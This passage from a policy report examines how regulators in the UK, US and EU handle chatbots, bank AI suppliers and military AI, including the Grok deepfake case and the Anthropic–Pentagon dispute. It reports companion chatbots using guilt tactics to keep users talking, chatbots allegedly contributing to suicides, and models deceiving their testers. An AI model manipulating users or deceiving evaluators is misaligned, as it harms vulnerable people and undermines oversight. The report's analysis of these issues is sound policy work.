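- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio.

Under the Online Safety Act, user-to-user and search services must reduce the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, protect children from harmful material (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). A pornography service that is neither of these only has to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. The Act does not cover chatbots that fit none of these three categories.

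Even when the Act covers a chatbot, the main duties apply to only some of its output. The material must be something that another user may encounter on a user-to-user service, or that people encounter in or through search results on a search service. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* gives the example of a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. If the same chatbot answered from what it learned in training, the duties would probably not apply to the answer.

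Ofcom interpreted "user-generated content" broadly in an open letter of November 2024, which followed reports of suicides linked to chatbots. Where users can build a chatbot and share it with others, as on Character.AI, Ofcom treated anything the chatbot produced as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts this interpretation because no other user can see a private reply. It is also unclear whether a search counts when the chatbot, not the user, decides to make it.

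| Kind of chatbot | Inside the Act? | What the duties apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that users build and share | Yes, user-to-user | Shared material; private replies are in dispute |
| Assistant that searches the live web | Yes, search | What it finds, but probably not what it composes |
| Chatbot built into a social network | Yes, user-to-user | What users share, but probably not private replies |
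| Standalone generator of pornographic images | Yes, pornography | Children's access |
| Private companion that does none of these | No | Nothing |

Ofcom official Mark Bunting said in November 2025 that the regulator decided "case by case". MLex reported that Ofcom had admitted chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area.

### Grok on X and Grok on its own

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available as a standalone service and through an account on Musk's social network, X. In early January 2026, reports emerged that people were using the account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

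X is a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could ask whether the company had assessed the risk of such images, tried to stop people from encountering them, and removed them quickly. Ofcom also had good access to information. It sent X legally binding demands, and in February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

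On 3 February, however, Ofcom (2026) announced that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". It could consider only whether xAI was keeping children away from pornography. Ofcom was still deciding whether to investigate those age checks, so Digital Policy Alert went too far in recording the announcement as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

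Suppose a man makes a fake nude image of a colleague on X and posts it, then makes another in the standalone app and keeps it. The Act requires X to deal with the risk of the first image but gives xAI no comparable duty over the second. The man still commits a crime by making the second image, because creating such an image without consent became an offence on 6 February 2026.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how xAI developed Grok and whether the company had safeguards against using personal data to make harmful images. The standalone service was therefore within another British regulator's reach, although it was outside most of Ofcom's mandate.

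By October Ofcom had made no finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

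### What Parliament changed

On 16 February 2026 the government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). In April Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act, which, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, created offences aimed at AI tools for making intimate images and child sexual abuse material. That closes a gap in criminal law, because models optimised to produce abuse images of children had previously been legal.

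The new law also requires user-to-user and search services to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person it shows. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the duty extends to copies that are "the same, or substantially the same". The duty helps victims once an image has spread, but it does not stop a standalone chatbot from making one.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulation, so that it covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit the most serious listed offences. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who objected to the use of "these wide-ranging powers".

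Ministers have not yet used the power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 that runs until 26 January 2027, and plans to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation covers image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. Until the regulations take effect, Ofcom has no more power over images people make privately on standalone Grok than it had in February.

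### Harm without illegal content

Even then, the regulations will not cover most emotional dependence, because the new power extends the Act's duties on illegal content but not its separate duties to protect children from legal material such as bullying. If a companion chatbot encourages a 14-year-old girl to kill herself, that can be illegal content, and the regulations could require the provider to guard against it. But telling her every evening that her friends are tired of her and that only the chatbot understands her is probably legal, so the new power does not cover it.

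The government's planned ban on social media for under-16s may miss companion chatbots too. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, quotes a minister who described the ban as covering user-to-user platforms that let people post material and have an algorithm. A chatbot that talks privately with one person fits that description badly. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 is a better prospect. According to Reed Smith's *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety*, it lets ministers require "specified internet services" to restrict children's access. Ministers could perhaps specify companion chatbots, though an age limit would not protect lonely adults.

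Rei-Anderson thinks the problem is more fundamental than scope, because the Act is designed around limiting the spread of bad material. For example, a provider's risk assessment must consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content may spread, but a conversation between one person and a chatbot doesn't spread. Monitoring such conversations for harm would also mean reading them, which would reduce users' privacy. DCMS accepts that harm is harder for regulators to find in chatbot conversations because they are private and often last for hours. Even with a wider mandate, Ofcom would therefore find these conversations harder to access than public posts and would have to rely heavily on companies' records.

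### How strong the evidence is

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups use them for companionship. This shows how many people are exposed to chatbots, but not how many are harmed. The AI Security Institute found that people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less, which is closer to the evidence of harm a regulator needs.

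*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on chatbot dependence, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no control group without a chatbot.

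Evidence about product design is easier for a regulator to act on, because a company can change its chatbot's replies more readily than it can cure users' loneliness. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking longer after they had said goodbye. The study did not measure lasting harm.

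OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The company devised the measure itself and warned that such conversations are hard to detect.

Chatbots can also help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Users with depression reported an average 51% fall in symptoms, a larger improvement than in a waiting-list group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard most people don't have when they confide in a general chatbot.

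The most serious claims come from lawsuits. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI's maker in 2024, alleging that its chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old made similar allegations against OpenAI, which denies responsibility. The defendants in the Florida case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the suicide. These lawsuits are good reasons to investigate, but they don't establish that a chatbot caused a death.

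### The FDA's test of intended use

In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A customer's private use of the product is not normally enough to establish the maker's intention.

An app advertised as a treatment for depression is therefore a medical device, and may need the FDA's permission before it goes on sale. The same app sold as a friend probably isn't a medical device, even if depressed people use it in the same way. A general assistant that millions of people use as a therapist probably isn't one either. In 2016, Congress also exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease.

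Without the test, the FDA might have to license diaries and self-help books. But the test also gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims, and so to avoid the trials needed to support them. Woebot Health closed its therapy chatbot in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General chatbots that had made no medical claims stayed on the market.

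The FDA's advisers on digital health met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The agency asked them to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, and then versions for sale without a prescription and for children. They discussed how such a device should handle suicidal thoughts and when a human should take over. These questions also matter for general chatbots, but the meeting concerned medical devices.

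In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on "general wellness" products but kept the same line between treatment and companionship. The agency still leaves low-risk products alone if they promise only such things as relaxation or stress management. The policy does not cover products that claim to treat an anxiety disorder.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, whether or not a product makes a medical claim, so it already had a mandate over companion chatbots. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested these chatbots for harm to children, made money from engagement and enforced their age limits.

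The companies had to reply, which gave the FTC better access than a voluntary request would have. But the FTC was using a power meant for studying an industry, and it cannot fine a company or require product changes through such an inquiry alone. These inquiries can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

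States moved faster. New York had already passed a law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025. Providers must have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services, and must remind users during long conversations that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, adds protections for children, including reminders at least every three hours to take a break.

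California's law avoids the weakness in the FDA's test because it defines a companion chatbot mainly by what the system can do. A system that gives human-like answers and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations may qualify even if its maker calls it an assistant. From July 2027, providers must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give a public body regular data on suicide risk but not on dependence, since a person can be deeply attached to a chatbot without mentioning suicide.

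In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. The ban closes a gap for products presented as therapists, but it may not cover a chatbot sold as a friend.

### Missing categories or slow regulators?

Some UK critics blame Ofcom. In April 2025 Andy Burrows, who runs the suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, said the regulator had "repeatedly declined" to state whether chatbots could trigger the duties on illegal content (The Star, *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns*, 2025). Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister who helped design the law, told a House of Lords committee in November 2026 that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take", though he was speaking about the Act in general and admitted he was "not its most impartial observer" (Communications and Digital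 Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

Ofcom told the same committee that it must consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights and hear from companies before it decides. Smith thinks this describes its constraints fairly. He adds that the government expected the Act to cover about 100,000 providers worldwide, many of them tiny, so a rule written for X may also apply to a discussion forum run by a volunteer.

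The missing category better explains the lack of enforcement over images made privately on standalone Grok, because even a faster or bolder Ofcom would have had no duty to enforce. Ministers and Parliament bear more of the blame for the delay in adding that category. Ofcom's 2024 letter shows that officials knew of suicides linked to chatbots more than a year before the Grok scandal, yet in December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still asking MPs to point out any gaps (Hersey, 2025).

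The criticism that Ofcom has been slow is more justified in the case of X. X's duties on illegal content had been in force for almost ten months when the scandal broke, and nine months later Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision.

In the US, the FDA lacked a category for general chatbots, whereas the FTC had broad authority and chose to begin with a study. The FTC had some reason for caution, because to show that a practice is unfair, it must establish that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and that the benefits do not outweigh the harm. A correlation between heavy use and loneliness would be weak evidence for such a case. A chatbot that falsely claims to be a licensed therapist is much easier to act against, because the FTC could treat the claim as deception without proving that anyone became dependent.

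## Bank supervisors and AI shared across the financial system

Bank supervisors have much stronger powers over banks than Ofcom or the FDA has over chatbots. Their examiners can read a bank's internal records, question its staff and order it to change its practices. But supervisors have much less authority over the companies that supply a bank's AI, and examiners who check one bank at a time may miss a fault that many banks share.

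### Examining the bank and not its supplier

Suppose a bank rents a model to screen loan applications. An examiner can ask who checks the model's answers, how often it is wrong and what the bank would do if it stopped working. But the bank can't tell the examiner how the developer trained the model or what changed in last week's update, because the bank doesn't know.

The US Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine certain services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Congress had tasks such as bookkeeping and cheque sorting in mind, but the Act also covers "similar functions", which may well include loan screening by a rented AI model. It is much less clear that an examiner could use the Act to inspect how a developer trained a general-purpose model.

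Examiners have met resistance even at companies the Act seems to cover. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that when Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia, an employee accompanied them and they could read documents only on Amazon's laptops.

Banks want regulators to examine more of their suppliers. The American Bankers Association has asked them to "expand the universe" of suppliers subject to examination, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) warns that suppliers are growing in number, market power and complexity. The same association urged regulators, in a statement published by the American Fintech Council (2026), to use the 1962 Act to deal with suppliers directly. Banks have an interest in this because official inspections would spare them some work, but they also know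 best how little suppliers tell them.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises large national banks. Earlier in 2026 it updated its guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. The updated guidance, *Bulletin 2026-13* (OCC, 2026), left out generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they were "novel and rapidly evolving". In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. They wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

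The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4 with a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. It covers banks' use of AI in "normal-course business activities", including lending decisions, payments, fraud detection, customer service and trading. Its sixteen components include privacy, cybersecurity and internal audit.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a model wrongly approves loans, for example, the bank has a credit problem and should manage it as one. This is sensible for a single bank, because a bad loan costs the same whether a person or a model approved it. The OCC also says it does not require banks to add up their AI risks across the business. A bank that uses one model for lending, fraud checks and customer service could assess each use separately and never calculate what it would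 lose if the model failed in all three.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the consequences of a failure, how much the bank lets the system do on its own, and how closely people oversee it. The model's sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start a payment may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, and what else depends on the system.

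These factors describe the situation inside one bank, so a use of AI could belong in a low tier at every bank and still endanger the financial system. For example, a model might summarise company news for traders, who make every decision themselves. One bank would lose little from a bad summary, but if traders at forty banks read the same false report of a bankruptcy, they might all sell the company's bonds within minutes.

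The OCC's framework covers suppliers under "Third-Party & Vendor Risk", which it groups with testing and audit as one of the ways a bank obtains evidence that its controls work. An examiner therefore looks at how well the bank manages its supplier. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's internal reports on AI may also include "concentrations", which could reveal heavy reliance on one company. Including them is optional, however, and the framework as a whole creates no enforceable standards. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely anyway.

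### Lighter rules on suppliers

Two months before the framework, the OCC and three other federal agencies proposed new guidance on how banks should manage suppliers of all kinds. It would replace guidance from 2023 that the agencies now consider too detailed. The Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) analysis describes several changes that matter for AI:

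- Banks would no longer be expected to keep a full inventory of their suppliers, though the agencies say one "may be useful".
- The agencies would drop the idea of "critical activities" and ask banks to weigh how likely and how large a harm is.
- Examiners would give more weight to a bank's own "reasonable judgment" about risk.

Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated business. That gives each bank a strong reason to choose its suppliers carefully, but no reason to care whether its competitors have chosen the same ones. The banks' inventories of supplier relationships are the obvious place to start for anyone who wants to find out how many banks depend on one model. Banks could leave out only relationships that pose limited risk, but each bank would judge that risk from its own point of view.

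On the same day, however, the agencies sought more oversight of core service providers, Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*. These companies run banks' basic accounts and payments, and they sometimes tell banks little. The OCC (2025) had already listed AI and cloud computing among the essential services that support those core functions, and noted that the suppliers were consolidating.

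In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising a bank, fearing that they will obstruct oversight of AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The concern is reasonable, because a weakness in a bank's use of AI may not look like a material financial risk until it has cost money.

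Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. That is probably true for individual banks, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is only one of many supervisors. State agencies oversee about 79% of US banks, mostly smaller ones, and their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for AI in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. A model used by banks of every size could pass dozens of separate examinations without any examiner knowing how widely banks rely on it.

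### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious AI error on any given day. If each bank uses a different model and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten err on the same day is 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20. The expected wait for such a day is about 20 million times the age of the universe.

Now suppose all ten banks rent the same model and every error comes from a fault in it. When one bank errs, they all do. The chance that all ten err together is 1 in 100, so it happens three or four times a year.

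| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank errs today | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that at least one bank errs | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten err | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 100 |

An examiner at any one bank sees only the first row, which is identical in both cases. She could correctly report a 1% error rate without knowing which system her bank belongs to. The second row is also misleading, because the banking system has far fewer days with an error when banks share a model. A regulator who only counted those days would think the shared model was safer.

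Real banks fall between these extremes, since they add their own data, checks and staff to a rented model. But even if only a tenth of each bank's risk comes from a common fault, the chance that all ten err together is still about 1 in 1,000, because they would almost never all err by coincidence.

A supervisor can find the common fault by comparing banks. Ten banks' error logs would reveal it if they showed errors on the same dates. A list of the model and version each bank uses would also reveal it, and is better because a supervisor can use it before anything goes wrong.

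Some evidence suggests that firms share suppliers to a worrying degree. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI, and a third of their AI uses came from outside suppliers. The three most commonly named model suppliers made up 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022. The survey counted names rather than how much firms depended on each supplier, so it gives only a rough idea of concentration.

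### Who watches the whole system

Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that most financial regulation deals with individual institutions, whereas many of them might rely on the same underlying AI model. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments set up or strengthened bodies to monitor risks across institutions, and three of these now study AI.

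The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has the clearest mandate. The law requires it to identify and reduce risks to the UK financial system as a whole, and allows it to make recommendations to anyone and direct the bank regulators on certain matters. In April 2025 it published a study of AI that described several ways a shared model could do damage. Banks might all underestimate the same risk and lend too much, or trading systems might sell the same assets at the same time and deepen a crash. An outage at one supplier could also interrupt services at many firms. The committee has identified the danger in the ten-bank example, but this doesn't establish how large the danger is.

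The Financial Stability Board is an international body with no power over any company. In a 2025 report, it found that generative AI depends on a few suppliers and that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring the technology. They lacked comparable data and often used different definitions. The board can recommend better data, but national authorities have to collect it.

In the US, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, is responsible for monitoring AI risks across the financial system. It first named AI as a vulnerability in 2023 and announced an AI working group in December 2025. The council can place a large non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision, but only if at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets are tied to financial activities. An AI developer wouldn't qualify, however many banks relied on it. The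 council also has many other concerns, and federal documents about AI in general contain little about finance considering how vulnerable it is.

Bank supervisors are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited by Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. Schroeder reports that US regulators have asked banks which advanced models they use and how they limit and monitor them. If the regulators combined the answers, they would have much of the list they need.

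### Critical third parties in the UK

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave UK regulators direct powers over some of the companies that supply banks. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the FCA can then demand information from the supplier, investigate it and make rules for it. A designated supplier must report serious incidents and test how it would cope with a disruption.

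The rules took effect on 1 January 2025. That October, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted services around the world, including at Lloyds and Halifax. A year after the rules began, the Treasury had not designated Amazon or any other company, as the House of Commons Treasury Committee pointed out in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026).

The committee accused the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". It asked the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers, and the regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. The Bank replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks and strengthen the system, and promised to consider the recommendations. The FCA welcomed the committee's interest, but it has generally opposed special rules for AI because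 the technology changes quickly, and prefers to apply its existing rules on consumer protection and managers' responsibility.

The FCA has a fair argument against writing detailed rules for banks, since they might be out of date within a year. But the argument does little to explain the delay in designating suppliers. Designation depends on how much the financial system relies on a company, and the system's reliance on Amazon was not new.

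The EU moved faster under a similar law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025 its financial supervisors designated 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly builds AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Banks often use those companies' models through the big cloud providers, so supervisors may still learn something about how the models are delivered.

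Both laws are mainly about keeping services running, which suits outages because everybody notices them. But a model that gives every bank the same wrong estimate of a borrower's risk is still running, so its supplier may have no disruption to report. Designating the supplier would let regulators question it about the error, but only if they already suspected one.

### What an AI stress test would add

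The Bank of England has already shown how to test firms together. In an exercise that ended in November 2024, it asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden shock in financial markets. It then told them how their combined responses would affect the market and asked again. Some firms had been counting on loans that banks would have refused to make in the crisis, which the Bank couldn't have discovered by asking only the borrowers or only the banks.

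The exercise was not about AI, and more than a year later the Treasury Committee was still calling for an AI test. An AI test could work in much the same way. The Bank would tell every firm that a popular model had begun to overstate the risk of commercial property loans, collect their responses, and work out the effect on lending and prices. But people at the firms would have to predict what their software would do, and trading agents might react in ways that their own operators don't expect. The Bank might therefore need to run the agents themselves in a simulated market. That requires access to the systems, and the methods for doing it are still immature.

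### Borrowing to build AI

In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. In its Financial Stability Report, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". An example of circular financing is a chip maker investing in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. Trouble at one company can then quickly spread to the other. The Bank also thought share prices looked stretched and depended on AI producing the profits that investors expected.

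This warning is about who has lent money to the AI industry, while the ten-bank example is about how AI behaves once banks use it. A bank that has never used AI could lose heavily on loans to data centres, and a faulty model could ruin a bank with no such loans even if the AI industry were thriving.

Supervisors are much better equipped to handle concentrated lending to the AI industry than banks' reliance on the same AI model. They have decades of experience with banks that lend too much to one industry, and rules on capital and large exposures apply to loans for data centres as they do to loans for office blocks. Losses on these loans also appear in accounts that examiners already read, although funds and other lenders outside the banking system disclose less. Examiners could not tell from any of these figures that ten banks rely on the same model. The OCC's framework covers how a bank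 uses AI, but not what it lends to AI companies.

The two dangers could still combine. If lenders lost confidence and a heavily indebted supplier went bankrupt, the banks that used its model might have to replace it quickly, perhaps all with the same rival's model.

### A power not used, or no power at all

Up to January 2026, UK authorities failed to use powers they already had. The Financial Policy Committee had a mandate covering the whole financial system, and the Treasury could have brought the main suppliers under supervision without a new law. A wider mandate would have changed little if ministers and regulators were unwilling to use their existing powers.

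US mandates have some gaps. The Oversight Council can't designate an AI developer, and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, has no authority to examine their technology suppliers. In May 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, again called on Congress to grant that authority. The other banking agencies can examine suppliers under the 1962 Act, but they would need to interpret it more boldly, or get a clearer law, before they could question a developer about its model.

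In both countries, the gap in monitoring shared misjudgment is mostly one of capacity. Nobody has a reliable way to predict how thousands of trading agents built on a few models would behave in a crash. Finding out which banks use which models is far easier, and regulators need no new power over AI developers to do it. The OCC could ask the banks it supervises for the name and version of every model they use in important decisions, and compare the answers.

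## Military and government use of AI

Governments also use AI to fight wars, gather intelligence and watch people. Several of the main civilian texts on AI expressly exclude military and national security work. In 2026, the best-known attempt to limit the US military's use of AI came from a company, Anthropic, which had put two restrictions in its contract terms. The Defense Department punished Anthropic for keeping those restrictions.

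### What the texts exclude

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so a private contractor that runs software for an intelligence agency is as exempt as the agency.

The EU AI Act's military exemption depends on how a system is used, so the same software can be covered for one use and exempt for another. The exemption applies to "AI systems", meaning finished products, and does not mention general-purpose models. A model on the civilian market therefore probably stays under the AI Office even if an army also uses it.

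The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence altogether. A country "shall not be required" to apply it to national security, but may choose to. The European Commission (2025) explained that exempt security work must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. However, a country that uses the exemption doesn't have to set up the oversight that the convention otherwise requires, so no new body would check whether its security work meets those standards. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and criticises its unclear limits.

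The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and limited it to the non-military domain. This exclusion matters less than the other two because the panel only summarises research and cannot inspect anything. Defence ministries can still read its findings, for example that models deceive their testers, but the panel cannot tell governments how the same fault would affect a weapon.

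### Why governments exclude them

The first reason is legal. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute places national defence outside the organisation's scope, so neither the AI Act nor the convention could simply have included defence.

This argument is weaker for national security than for defence. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments couldn't escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when they ordered phone companies to hand over customers' data. The AI Act's exemption seems designed to prevent similar reasoning, since it covers private companies as well as the state. Verfassungsblog also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. The Act applies if police use software to identify people at a protest,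 but if the government decides that the protesters threaten national security and gives the job to its intelligence service, it can argue that the Act doesn't apply.

Secrecy is a more practical reason for leaving military AI out of a civilian regulator's mandate. A published test of a targeting system would help an enemy fool it, and the regulator would need staff with security clearances and secure computers before it could begin work.

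Governments also say that other rules already apply. Recital 24, the passage that explains the Act's exemption, calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. International law restricts what an army may do with a weapon. Most countries have also agreed, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to check whether new weapons are lawful before using them. But each country reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The case for excluding military AI from civilian law therefore depends on how well the military's own overseers work.

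### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

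Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

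Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and surveillance for different reasons. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and kill targets by itself, an objection that better models could remove. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that "existing law was not written to address".

To illustrate the second argument, suppose an agency buys the location records of ten million phones from a data broker. American agencies have bought such records without a warrant, and whether they need one is disputed. Most analysts could once have done little with so many records except look up a particular phone. A model could work out where each owner sleeps, worships and attends political meetings, and write a short profile of each. If the purchase is lawful, "all lawful uses" might well permit the profiles.

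### The ultimatum and the ban

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

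Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

The department argued that a company willing to impose conditions might interfere with a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked that episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás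 Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The technical part of this argument was weak. Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The government's lawyers then argued from trust instead, and at a hearing in May one of them spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That worry is more reasonable, because a company that trains each new version can build new refusals into it, and a military that depends on the model would have to accept them or keep the old version.

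### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
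| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, it was for refusing a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

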